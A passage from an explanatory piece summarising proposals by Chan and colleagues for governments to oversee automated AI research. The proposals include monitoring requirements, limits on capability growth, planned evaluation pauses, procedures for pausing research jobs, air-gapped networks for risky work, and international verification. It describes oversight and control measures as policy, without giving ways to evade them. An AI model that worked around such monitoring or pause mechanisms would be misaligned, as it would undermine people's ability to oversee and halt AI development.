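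Once governments knew what was happening, they could set conditions for continuing. A company might have to show that it was monitoring its automated research properly, or get agreement from a wider group of people before giving AIs more of the work. Governments could also limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Even if each generation takes months, it could be an enormous improvement on the last, and this limit addresses that danger more directly than the other proposals do. But nobody can measure a new model's ability until it is at least partly trained, so training would have to pause at planned points for evaluators to test it.

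Chan and colleagues also want data-centre operators and AI companies to prepare procedures for pausing particular research jobs. Control Room shows that a company can build a pause mechanism for its own use. A public version would raise the harder question of who may order a pause and on what evidence. Some of the riskiest evaluations and research would take place on networks with no physical connection to the outside.

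Countries face the same problem of competition on a larger scale. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing information about incidents, practising with war games, and developing the tools to verify an agreement before anyone signs one. They acknowledge that delaying progress would have drawbacks, including later medical treatments. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could be abused, for instance by a government that used it against every company except one it favoured.
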